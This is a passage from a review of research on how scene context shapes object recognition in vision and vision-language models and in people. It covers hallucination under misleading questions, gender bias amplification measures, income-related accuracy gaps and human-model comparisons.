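The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on new photographs from two other collections, OpenImages and Objects365, where 80% of the questions were misleading. InternVL3-14B got 30.4% of the answers wrong and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 18.8%. On COCO, switching from InternVL3-14B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B barely changed the error rate (6.6% and 6.4%), although the researchers had predicted an improvement. COCO's misleading questions turned out to be easy, and about 70% of them got a correct answer from all 21 models, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The share of misleading questions is not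 enough to predict how much they reduce accuracy.

A simpler rule, picking the model with the fewest false reports on POPE's adversarial questions, would also have chosen Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Choosing by total POPE error gave a model that trailed the best candidate by 21 points on OpenImages, so the adversarial questions contain useful information that is lost in the total. Another rule switched to the model with the fewest adversarial false reports once misleading questions became common. On test sets where only the scene could mislead, this rule did at least as well as the full score, but Mohammad and Younis chose its switching point after seeing the results.

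Misleading questions are rare in ordinary use. Among 492 questions that people had written about whether an object was in a photograph, only 6.7% were misleading. For questions like those in this set, a model's ordinary errors matter more than its reliance on context.

### When the scene helps

The scene can also help a model name an object. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, asked six models to name the object in a marked region of a COCO photograph. They used inpainting to replace the original object with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly.

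The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, about 50% of the replacements that fitted the scene well and about 40% of the other replacements. The 10-point difference between the two groups of replacements is a better estimate of the scene's effect than the drop from the originals. Even well-fitting replacements scored 30 points below the originals, perhaps because they came from a wider range of objects that are harder to name. Inpainting damage probably doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy stayed at about 80% when the replacement was another object of the same kind.

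Merlo and colleagues also covered either the scene or the object with visual noise. For objects that fit the scene badly, accuracy kept rising as the noise hid more of the scene, which suggests that the scene had been distracting the models. Moderate noise over the scene helped with most other objects too, possibly because it made the region the models had to name stand out.

When heavy noise covered the original object, the models did better if they could still see the scene, probably because they named what usually belongs there. This works for a hidden laptop on an office desk, but if a piece of ham replaced the laptop, it would lead a model to report a laptop that isn't there. Even moderate noise over the object reduced accuracy to about 50% for originals and almost to zero for replacements of a different kind.

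In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) found that removing the scene can affect two models in opposite ways. They showed each model 2,392 objects, once in the full photograph and once against plain grey, and asked it to choose the object's name from eight options.

| Model | Full photograph | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62% | 71% |
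| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 76% |

These results have more than one possible explanation. The most obvious is that the scene distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. But each wrong option was an object typical of a different kind of scene, so a model that recognises a bathroom could choose the only bathroom object on the list without finding it in the picture. This may explain part of InternVL's 91%.

LLaVA could instead have improved on grey backgrounds because they left only one object to name. It had to choose which object was "present in the image", with no particular object marked, and a full photograph may also contain one of the supposedly wrong options. Marking the object in both versions and choosing wrong options that suit the same scene would remove both problems.

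## Measuring how scene context amplifies gender and other demographic bias

Scenes can affect how a model describes people as well as objects. If most of the cooks in the training photographs are women, a model may label a man at a stove as a woman. If it makes many such mistakes, its predictions will link women with cooking more strongly than its training labels did, which researchers call bias amplification.

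### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure of bias amplification and tried it on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and who takes part in it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / [*c*(*o*, man) + *c*(*o*, woman)]

where *c* counts the photographs with both labels. They calculated this score from the training labels and again from a model's predictions on new photographs. For cooking, the share of women was 0.66 in the training labels and 0.84 in the predictions:

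amplification = 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18

Women outnumbered men among the cooks by about 2 to 1 in the labels and by more than 5 to 1 in the predictions.

To score a whole model, Zhao and colleagues averaged this difference over all activities, using the gender with more than half of each activity's training labels. The average was 0.050 for 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 for 66 kinds of object in COCO. It was higher when one gender had more than 70% of the training labels, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

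*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that the measure leaves out bias already present in the training data. If two-thirds of the cooks in the training photographs are women, a model that labels two-thirds of cooks as women has an amplification of zero, however unrepresentative those photographs are.

### Why guessing from the kitchen pays

Suppose a model can see the cook clearly in half of the photographs. In the other half the cook is tiny or has turned away, and the model has only the kitchen to go on. If it always answers "woman" in these unclear cases, it is right 66% of the time. If it instead answers "woman" at random in 66% of them, it matches the training labels but is right only 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 55% of the time. Accuracy therefore favours always answering "woman", and the share of women in all its answers becomes

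0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.83

These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 0.84 that Zhao and colleagues found. The model in this example can correctly give every unclear cook a 66% probability of being a woman and still exaggerate the association when it turns each probability into a single answer.

The threshold for turning probabilities into answers can therefore greatly change the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalysed the COCO predictions from Zhao and colleagues' model in *Directional Bias Amplification*. The model had answered "man" for 75.6% of photographs, although only 71.2% showed one. Adjusting the threshold to make these shares match reduced the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Large errors for individual objects could still have cancelled out in that average.

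### Captions that infer gender from the scene

A captioning model can avoid guessing a person's gender by using a neutral word such as "person". In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested how often a standard captioning model named the wrong gender instead, after training on COCO photographs in which men outnumbered women by about 3 to 1. They also trained a version called Equalizer, which was penalised for favouring either gender when the person was hidden and for low confidence about gender when the person was visible.

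| Model and person shown | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, women | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Standard, men | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer, women | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Equalizer, men | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The standard model's errors could come from a general tendency to write "man", the more common word. To test whether it also used the scene, Burns and colleagues covered one small square of a photograph at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell. Across 1,000 photographs, the square that caused the largest drop was on the person only 43% of the time, compared with 21% for a random square. The model often relied on something else, such as an umbrella or a truck.

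Human captions for people with motorcycles used a male word in 40% of cases, while the standard model used one in 81%. Part of this difference probably comes from the model using gendered words more often than people do. For umbrellas, the share of female words rose from 40% in human captions to 64% in the model's.

These comparisons treat the human captions as correct, which is questionable. Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes named a gender that the picture didn't show, for instance by calling a fully covered snowboarder a man. If annotators also guess gender from the scene, a model that copies their guesses will count as accurate and show no amplification. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify, so the labels record only how they looked to the annotators. Using only two categories also leaves out non-binary people.

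### From scene to person and from person to scene

Amplification can work in two directions. A model may guess "woman" because it sees an oven, or report an oven because it sees a woman. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the measure from Zhao and colleagues mixes these directions and can even give the wrong sign. Their example, with ovens as the object, has 120 photographs:

| | Oven | No oven |
|---|---|---|
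| Men | 30 | 60 |
| Women | 20 | 10 |

Ovens appear in two-thirds of the photographs of women and one-third of the photographs of men, so they are associated with women. But there are more photographs of men overall, and men appear in 30 of the 50 photographs with ovens, so the older measure classifies ovens as associated with men.

Suppose a model labels everyone's gender correctly but reports an oven in every photograph of a woman and in none of a man. This exaggerates the real association as much as possible. Yet men's share of the reported ovens falls from 0.6 to 0, so the older measure gives −0.6, which would suggest a large reduction in bias.

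Wang and Russakovsky first check whether a gender and an object appear together more often than chance would predict. They then calculate two differences, in which the condition after the vertical bar refers to the true labels:

person to scene = *P*(model reports oven | man) − *P*(oven | man)

scene to person = *P*(model reports man | oven) − *P*(man | oven)

They reverse the sign for pairs that appear together less often than chance, then average over all pairs. In the example, the person-to-scene difference for men is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, which becomes 1/3 after the reversal. The difference for women is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The average is 0.33, which correctly indicates amplification. The scene-to-person score is zero because the model predicted every gender correctly.

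The same problem occurred with real oven photographs in COCO. Men appeared in 56% of them, less than their share of the whole collection. The model lowered that figure by 10 points, and the older measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

Separating the directions also shows where a mistake comes from. For keyboards, men's share rose from 0.70 in the labels to 0.83 in the predictions. The problem was in how the model predicted gender, since it predicted "man" for 78% of the photographs with keyboards when only 70% showed a man. It wasn't adding keyboards to pictures of men, because it predicted them in 0.20% of those pictures when 0.32% had one.

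Wang and Russakovsky then trained models on photographs with the people visible or masked. Masking people raised scene-to-person amplification from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected if a model relies more on the scene when the person is hidden. Person-to-scene amplification was close to zero with people visible and slightly negative with them masked. The 95% intervals for the two scene-to-person figures nearly overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

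A captioning model that always writes "person" has no scene-to-person amplification, but it can still add objects that fit the person's apparent gender. Wang and Russakovsky found that Equalizer sometimes did this even as it corrected the gendered word. Later directional measures include *DPA* (2024) for classifiers and the one in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) for captions.

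### Why balancing the labels is not enough

Gender can also affect a model's predictions even when gender is not one of its outputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured this through leakage, or how accurately a second program can guess a person's labelled gender from the first model's predictions alone.

1. They train the program to guess gender from the true object or activity labels. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage.
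2. They train another program to guess gender from the recognition model's outputs. Its accuracy is the model leakage.
3. They randomly change true labels until these are as inaccurate as the model, then measure dataset leakage again. This estimates the leakage from a model whose mistakes are random.
4. They subtract the result of step 3 from the model leakage to get the amplification.

Balancing the training photographs for a single label may not reduce bias. Burns and colleagues describe a classifier that associated Black people with basketball even though Black and white people appeared in similar numbers of basketball pictures. Suppose a collection has 900 pictures of white people and 100 of Black people, with 20 basketball pictures in each group. Basketball then appears in about 2% of the pictures of white people and 20% of the pictures of Black people, so a person's race still helps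 predict the label.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing photographs until every label appeared about equally often with men and women. This left 6,156 of COCO's 22,826 training photographs. For all the figures below, guessing would give 50%.

| Training photographs | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Expected from random mistakes | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 67.7 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
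| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 63.2 | 52.9 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all | 68.3 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 21.6 |

Balancing reduced model leakage but not amplification. Wang and colleagues think unlabelled things in the pictures are the cause. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the balanced set, but children often appear in cooking photographs and, across all photographs, appear with women more often than with men. A model can learn to associate children with cooking and then report cooking too often for women. Preventing this would require labelling and balancing the children too, along with everything else that differs between the groups.

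The method may also overstate the amplification. The programs that guessed gender from true labels received yes-or-no answers, while those that guessed from the model's outputs received numerical scores, which carry more information. A model might give "tie" a probability of 0.30 in one photograph and 0.01 in another. Neither score counts as reporting a tie, but the first photograph is more likely to show a man. The comparison would be fairer if both sets of programs received yes-or-no answers.

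Wang and colleagues blacked out the boxes around people to see how much amplification remained. It fell to 5.3 points on COCO and 10.1 on imSitu, about half the original values. The remaining amplification must come from the surroundings or from the size and shape of the black boxes. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026).

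### How widely gender cues are spread

Balancing every possible cue is impractical because there are too many. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the gender labels of COCO photographs from different parts of the picture. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random photograph labelled "female" above a random one labelled "male". Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

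| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Photograph with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Photograph with a black box over the person | 70.8% |
| White box on black, showing only size and position | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

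Average colour probably helps because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. On average, women fill 18% of the picture and men 13%. No small group of objects accounts for the result, since a list of ten randomly chosen kinds of object also gave 58.0%.

The scores show that the surroundings contain information about gender, but they don't show whether a given model uses it. When the person is visible, adding the background raises the AUC by only 0.7 points.

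Some methods try to reduce bias by erasing gender cues from the picture. Meister and colleagues tested one such method, by Wang and colleagues, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were background. A person usually fills less than a fifth of the picture, so removing pixels at random would probably take an even larger share from the background. The method therefore seems to target people. But it also erased about a fifth of the background, which may contain objects the model is supposed to recognise.

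Meister and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to remove every gender cue without losing information the task needs. In COCO, for example, a skateboard is a gender cue, but an object recognition model still has to identify it. The researchers recommend accounting for gender openly, for example by measuring performance separately for each group. They also question whether "gender" is a coherent prediction target for these classifiers, since a prediction of "female" may mean little more than that the person appears with objects women usually hold in the dataset, such as umbrellas.

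### Household objects in unfamiliar homes

Differences between homes can affect recognition even when nobody is in the picture. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

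Average accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with a monthly income below $50 than in those above $3,500, and about 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Accuracy also rose with income within India, so differences between countries don't explain the whole pattern.

Unfamiliar surroundings are one possible reason for the gaps, as when a toothbrush appears in a home without a bathroom. But the objects also differ. The systems labelled a bar of soap in Nepal as food, while the British soap was in a dispenser. Some Dollar Street labels also describe an object's use, so "refrigerator" can mean pots that keep food cool. DeVries and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so the gaps they found don't measure how much the systems rely on context. Pasting the same bar of soap into photos of rooms from richer and poorer homes would help isolate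 the effect of the room.

### Gender and context in vision-language models

CLIP also shows a gender gap on a COCO test set with equal numbers of men and women. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* reports that the ViT-B/16 version labelled 91.8% of the men and 85.6% of the women correctly. Since the only possible answers were "man" and "woman", it answered "man" for about 53% of the photographs. A slight general preference for "man" could produce the gap without any influence from the scene.

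The gap varied between objects, in line with how strongly each object co-occurred with men or women, which is better evidence for the scene's influence. Subtracting an estimate of the background's effect also reduced the gap from 6.2 points to between 0.8 and 2.6, mostly by improving accuracy for women. However, a method that changes only the text prompts reduced it to 1.4, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the background was responsible.

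*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5. A common test asks questions such as "Is this person selfish?" about photographs of people and subtracts the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. Hirota and colleagues repeated the test after altering the surroundings in the photographs. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap by an average of 20% of its original size, and slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one set of photographs.

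Percentages like these can exaggerate small changes. If the original gap were 2 points, a 166% change could mean it grew to 5.3 points or reversed to −1.3. Changing the brightness usually moved the gap by less than 10%, which suggests that the models don't react this strongly to every edit. But brightness is an imperfect control, because a modest change in brightness doesn't destroy detail the way blurring does.

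Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when the surroundings change. Changing only the person's apparent gender would test the models' response to gender more directly. Hirota's team avoided AI image editors because these can introduce their own biases. Photographing men and women in the same rooms, with the same objects and poses, would avoid that problem.

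## Comparing models with people

People also use the scene to recognise objects, so a model that does worse on a mailbox in a kitchen may share a weakness with human vision. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1970s, and some researchers have since tested people and models on the same pictures.

### Experiments on scenes and objects

*The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects* (Palmer, 1975) reports an experiment in which people saw a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then a brief flash of a drawing of one object. People correctly named objects that belonged in the scene, such as a loaf of bread, about 80% of the time, but objects that didn't, such as a mailbox, only about 40% of the time. The object appeared after the scene, so the surroundings couldn't hide it.

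In *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982), participants read an object's name, saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and said whether the object had been at a marked position. Some objects broke one or more of five rules: objects rest on something, solid objects hide what is behind them, and each kind of object has its usual scenes, positions and sizes. Participants missed these objects more often than objects that broke none of the rules.

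In *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, Davenport and Potter (2004) showed people colour pictures. According to *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes*, each picture appeared for only 80 milliseconds before another image replaced it to cut short its processing. Participants then named the object or the background. They named both better when the object fit the background.

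In a later naming experiment, reported in *The influence of scene context on object recognition* (2013), 14 participants correctly named 63.0% of objects on fitting backgrounds and 49.7% on unfitting ones. The researchers matched the two sets of pictures for how much the object's shape and features resembled the background's, so the 13-point difference probably comes from what the scenes depict.

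### Seeing or guessing

These results may reflect guessing, so they don't prove that people see an object better in a fitting scene. Someone who glimpses a kitchen and a blurred shape may guess "toaster", and that guess is often right. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* (2020) calls this explanation the functional isolation account, in which people process scene and object separately and combine them only when choosing an answer.

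Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, tested whether guessing could explain the results from Biederman and colleagues. Psychologists separate seeing from a habit of saying yes with a sensitivity score:

*d′* = *z*(share of yes answers when the object is present) − *z*(share of yes answers when it is absent)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Biederman and colleagues had combined the false "yes" answers for objects that fit the scene and objects that didn't. The following invented numbers show why this matters.

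| | Fitting object | Unfitting object |
|---|---|---|
| Yes when present | 80% | 60% |
| Yes when absent | 40% | 20% |
| *d′* with separate false answers | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| *d′* with false answers combined (30%) | 1.37 | 0.78 |

In this example, people see equally well the objects that fit the scene and those that don't, but they say yes more often when the object fits. Combining the false answers for both kinds of object makes people appear to see the fitting ones better.

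Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the original experiment and found the same advantage for objects that fit the scene. The advantage disappeared when they corrected for people's tendency to say yes. In another version, people saw the scene and then chose which of two objects it had contained. Both objects fit the scene equally well or equally badly, so people couldn't use the scene to guess the answer, and objects that fit again had no advantage. When people saw the object's name only after the scene and answered yes or no, they did better with objects that didn't fit.

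Later experiments have also found the scene effect, but many don't rule out guessing. Asking people to name the object instead of answering yes or no doesn't solve this, because they can still guess a likely name. *The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* (2014) tested a different explanation, that a fitting scene helps people know where to look. People recognised objects that fit the scene better and faster, and making the location more predictable did not significantly change this advantage.

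A stronger test is to ask people about details they can't guess from the scene. A kitchen makes a fridge likely, but not a particular fridge or an open door. In *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint* (1999), Hollingworth and Henderson asked people to tell apart two examples of the same kind of object, and people did no better when the object fit the scene. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (2025), Markov and Võ found that a fitting scene did give people an advantage when the detail was an object's state. Scenes clearly change people's answers, but it is still unclear how much they change what people see.

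This uncertainty matters less than it might seem for comparisons with models, because both people and models give final answers, and a right guess counts as correct for either. But to catch wrong guesses, a test also needs questions about absent objects, as in POPE, and a separate count of false reports for each kind of scene.

### When the scene helps people most

Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The Role of Context in Object Recognition*, explain how a scene could help before anyone has identified the objects in it. A coarse summary of the whole picture, such as its overall layout, is enough to recognise a street or a kitchen. That summary then predicts which objects are likely, where they will be and how large they should look. In terms of probability,

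*P*(object | its appearance, scene) ∝ *P*(its appearance | object, scene) × *P*(object | scene)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The scene should matter most when the appearance is ambiguous, as it was for the blurred camel.

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) tested this in ten experiments with 80 participants each, using 2,259 COCO photographs of 55 kinds of object. A box first showed where the object would be, then the picture appeared. In most experiments it stayed up for 200 milliseconds. The participant then typed one word to name the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched a word that other people had given with unlimited time.

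For the smallest objects, about one degree of visual angle across (half the width of a thumb at arm's length), people were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole photograph as with only the contents of the box. For objects eight times as wide, they were 1.1 times as accurate with the whole photograph as without it. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because accuracy on small objects without the scene was so low. But results reported later for the same kind of test also show a large difference in percentage points, with gains of 46 points for the smallest objects and 11 for the largest.

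The experiments also show what people need from the scene:

- Moderate blurring of the surroundings did no harm. The benefit disappeared only with very strong blurring.
- Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling those without the object made no difference, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces reduced accuracy.
- Textures with the same simple visual statistics as the scene, but no recognisable content, slightly reduced accuracy compared with showing only the box.
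- Seeing the surroundings for 25 milliseconds, before the object appeared alone, was enough to help.

These results fit the idea that people form a quick, coarse summary of the scene, but that summary must preserve some of the layout. Shortening the view from 200 to 50 milliseconds had little effect on accuracy. But when a patterned image followed a view of 50 or 100 milliseconds, the scene helped less, while recognition from the box alone did not change. Using the scene therefore seems to require some processing after the picture disappears.

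### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to several networks, including their own CATNet, which processes both an enlarged crop of the object and the whole picture. Like people, CATNet gained most from the scene when objects were small, and strong blurring or a wrong background removed the benefit.

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced another network, CRTNet, which also processes the object and the scene separately. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, then averages the two, giving the object-only prediction more weight the more confident it is.

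The table gives the percentage of correct answers for objects about two degrees of visual angle across. A fitting background comes from another photograph of the same kind of object, and an unfitting one comes from a photograph of a different kind of object. The detector Faster R-CNN was given the object's true bounding box, and DenseNet's input contained little more than the object.

| | Whole photograph | Box only | Pasted on fitting background | Pasted on unfitting background |
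|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.8 | 38.9 | 48.6 | 22.3 |
| CRTNet | 78.4 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| CATNet | 53.0 | 22.1 | 46.5 | 10.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.3 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 20.1 |
| DenseNet | 45.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 |

As in ImageNet-9, the choice of baseline changes the comparison. When the object moved from a fitting background to an unfitting one, CRTNet lost 40.2 points and people lost 26.3. Both sets of images had been through the same pasting. Measured from the whole photograph instead, the loss on an unfitting background was 37.2 points for CRTNet and 44.5 for people, which makes people seem more dependent on the scene. Pasting the object onto a fitting background had already lowered people's score by 18.2 points, but it did not lower CRTNet's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong relative sizes and unnatural edges hindered people.

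People also scored lower on fitting backgrounds to begin with, which left less room for a drop. They lost 54% of that score, and CRTNet lost 49% of its own. Across all four object sizes, people and CRTNet lost broadly similar shares, from about 70% for the smallest objects to about 20% for the largest. Faster R-CNN lost a smaller share than people at every size. So on glimpses of this kind, people are not clearly less dependent on the scene than networks are.

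Bomatter and colleagues also built OCD, the set of computer-rendered rooms that Acharya and colleagues later used for detecting misplaced objects. It breaks three of the rules that Biederman and colleagues studied, by lifting objects 25 centimetres into the air, putting them in unlikely places or enlarging them two to four times. People became less accurate in each case. Enlarging an object should make it easier to recognise, so the drop in accuracy for enlarged objects is good evidence that an unexpected size can mislead people. People found small objects that were both floating and out of place much harder to name than the same kinds of object against grey or noise. CRTNet showed a similar pattern.

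Bomatter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between CRTNet's accuracy and people's over 12 combinations of context and object size. A version of CRTNet that answered from the object alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation is not strong evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do. Much of it could arise because both people and networks recognize large objects more easily. It would be more informative to hold object size fixed and compare how much each change of scene lowers accuracy for people and for networks.

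Shuffling 16 pieces of a photograph made people less accurate but had no clear effect on CATNet, which did worse only when there were 64 pieces. CATNet may rely more than people do on which things are present and less on how they are arranged.

### Vision-language models and hidden objects

*Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2025) compared recognition of objects placed in intact and phase-scrambled simulated indoor scenes. Phase-scrambling keeps the overall amounts of coarse and fine detail but removes any recognisable layout. People recognised objects better in intact scenes, especially when the objects were partly hidden, crowded by other objects or seen from an unusual angle.

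Ordinary image networks did not show this advantage, while vision-language models such as CLIP came close to people's accuracy. The vision-language models behaved most like people in zero-shot classification, so the method used to get an answer from a model can affect how sensitive to context it appears.

Rajaei and colleagues conclude that modelling this sensitivity requires representations rich in meaning. That may be right, but CLIP's training set was also much larger and more varied than those of most ordinary image networks. The result also seems to conflict with those from CATNet and CRTNet, which used scene context without learning from captions. Both learned from COCO's cluttered photographs and processed the surroundings in a separate pathway, which may explain the difference.

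Tousi and colleagues (2025) gave people and models a rapid categorisation task with partly covered photographs. The vision-language models tested were more accurate than people on heavily covered pictures, while most models trained only on images did much worse. This doesn't show how much the models used the surrounding scene, because a model could also recognise an object from a small visible fragment.

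People and models also learn similar associations between objects and scenes. In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (2023), people judged which animals and scenes occur together. Their judgements correlated moderately with the similarities within each of four image networks, most strongly near the final layers.

Models also resemble people in how they infer a scene from an object. Vilas and colleagues showed two vision-language models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight kinds of scene it came from. LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both did better with objects that were large, common in that scene or rarely found elsewhere, and these properties also predict people's answers. However, this similarity doesn't mean that people and models rely equally on the scene when identifying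 a clearly visible object.

### Clear objects in strange company

The largest difference between people and a model appears in a study by Gairola and colleagues. Participants saw 200 generated scenes from STRANGE-Bench and listed every kind of object they could identify. Half the scenes showed one main object in a natural setting. The other half added other objects that, with some exceptions, never appear with it in COCO's training photographs. The table shows how often participants listed the main object and how often the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5.

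| | Object alone | Never-seen companions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 |
| DINOv3, standard fine-tuning | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 |

The human figures are averages over three raters, so the one-point drop amounts to about three answers out of 300. The raters saw the early version of the benchmark, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between people and the model, because the researchers tested the model on the same pictures. The model's drop was almost the same, 31.4 points, over all 1,169 scenes of these two kinds in that version.

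The result comes from one model at one threshold, and some of the missing objects may have had probabilities just below 0.5. The detectors tested on the later version handled unusual co-occurring objects much better. After training on pictures with extra objects pasted in, DINOv3 itself lost only 4 points, so a large loss isn't inevitable for this kind of network.

These people hardly needed the scene, whereas those in the experiments with brief views depended on it heavily. Viewing time is one likely reason, since Gairola and colleagues mention no time limit and the raters could probably look at each object in turn. The objects were also fairly large and clear. Showing people the same STRANGE-Bench scenes for 200 milliseconds would help separate the effect of time from that of clear pictures, but nobody has done this.

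### Making the comparison fair

Bomatter and colleagues call a completely fair comparison "close to impossible", partly because people have decades of visual experience. The test photographs also came from COCO, the same collection CATNet and CRTNet were trained on, which gave the networks an advantage because they could learn which objects tend to appear together in it. Zhu, Xie and Yuille's comparison on blacked-out photographs similarly favored the network, because only the network had trained on such pictures.

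Image size can also favour either people or models. Zhang and colleagues' participants used their own screens, so an object's apparent size depended on how far away they sat. The smallest objects were 16 to 32 pixels across in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. A network that shrinks the whole picture to a width of 224 pixels would reduce such an object to about 3 to 6 pixels across. CATNet and CRTNet avoid this by using enlarged crops.

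The answer options matter because people could type any word, while the networks chose from 55 labels. A person who typed "animal" for a distant sheep might be marked wrong, but a network without that option might pick "sheep". A short list can also make the answer easier to guess from the scene, which may have helped InternVL when Vilas and colleagues tested it on full photographs. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) notes that many claims of human-level vision rely on such closed lists and on counting an answer as correct if it is among a model's top five. In its more closely matched tests, recent models still matched or exceeded human accuracy.

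To compare how much people and models rely on context, a tester can show both the same objects on fitting and unfitting backgrounds and have them choose from the same list of answers. Different groups of people can see the pictures for 50 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds or as long as they like, to test whether unfitting backgrounds reduce accuracy less when people have more time. If people with unlimited time name an object equally well on both backgrounds, the picture contains enough information to recognise it without relying on the background. A model that fails only on the unfitting background is then relying on the background more than it needs to.

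## Comparing models by architecture, size and training data

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues reported on ImageNet-9 that more accurate networks were better at guessing the class from a background alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background did not match the object. The table gives scores, in per cent, for five networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Background alone | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
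|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s | 67.9 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| Most accurate network | 80.0 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

The trends are rough. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but one's gap is twice the other's, and the gap doesn't fall at all among the three most accurate networks. The pattern is clearer in five networks trained only on the nine classes. From the least to the most accurate, their accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% to 45.7%, while the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points. All five were trained on the same photographs, so differences in training data can't explain this pattern.

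Both trends can hold because one test hides the object and the other shows it. Suppose a camel stands on grass. A weak network treats the grass as 10 to 1 evidence for a cow and the animal's shape as 4 to 1 evidence for a camel, so it predicts "cow" at odds of 2.5 to 1. A stronger network extracts more evidence from both, with 19 to 1 for a cow from the grass and 100 to 1 for a camel from the shape. If the camel is hidden, the stronger network favors "cow" at 19 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for the weak one. If the camel is visible, the stronger network predicts "camel" at odds of about 5 to 1.

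### How a ceiling on accuracy shrinks the gap

In this example, the stronger network gives the grass more weight but would have the smaller background gap. A gap depends on how well a model recognises objects as well as on how much the background influences it, and the gap must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose a misleading background halves every model's odds of a right answer. A model that gets 70% right on suitable backgrounds has odds of 70 to 30. Halving them gives 35 to 30, or 54% accuracy, a loss of 16 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 8 points, and one that starts at 98% loses 2.

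The same calculation removes most of the trend on ImageNet-9. For MobileNet-v3s, moving from same-class to random-class backgrounds divides the odds of a right answer by

(0.697 / 0.303) / (0.561 / 0.439) ≈ 1.8

The figure is 1.7 for the most accurate network. Among the networks trained on nine classes, it is 2.7 for the least accurate and 2.9 for the most accurate. This check is rough because it treats all pictures as equally hard, but it suggests that the better networks mainly improved at recognising objects and relied on the background about as much as before. They still make fewer mistakes on misleading backgrounds, which may be all a user cares about.

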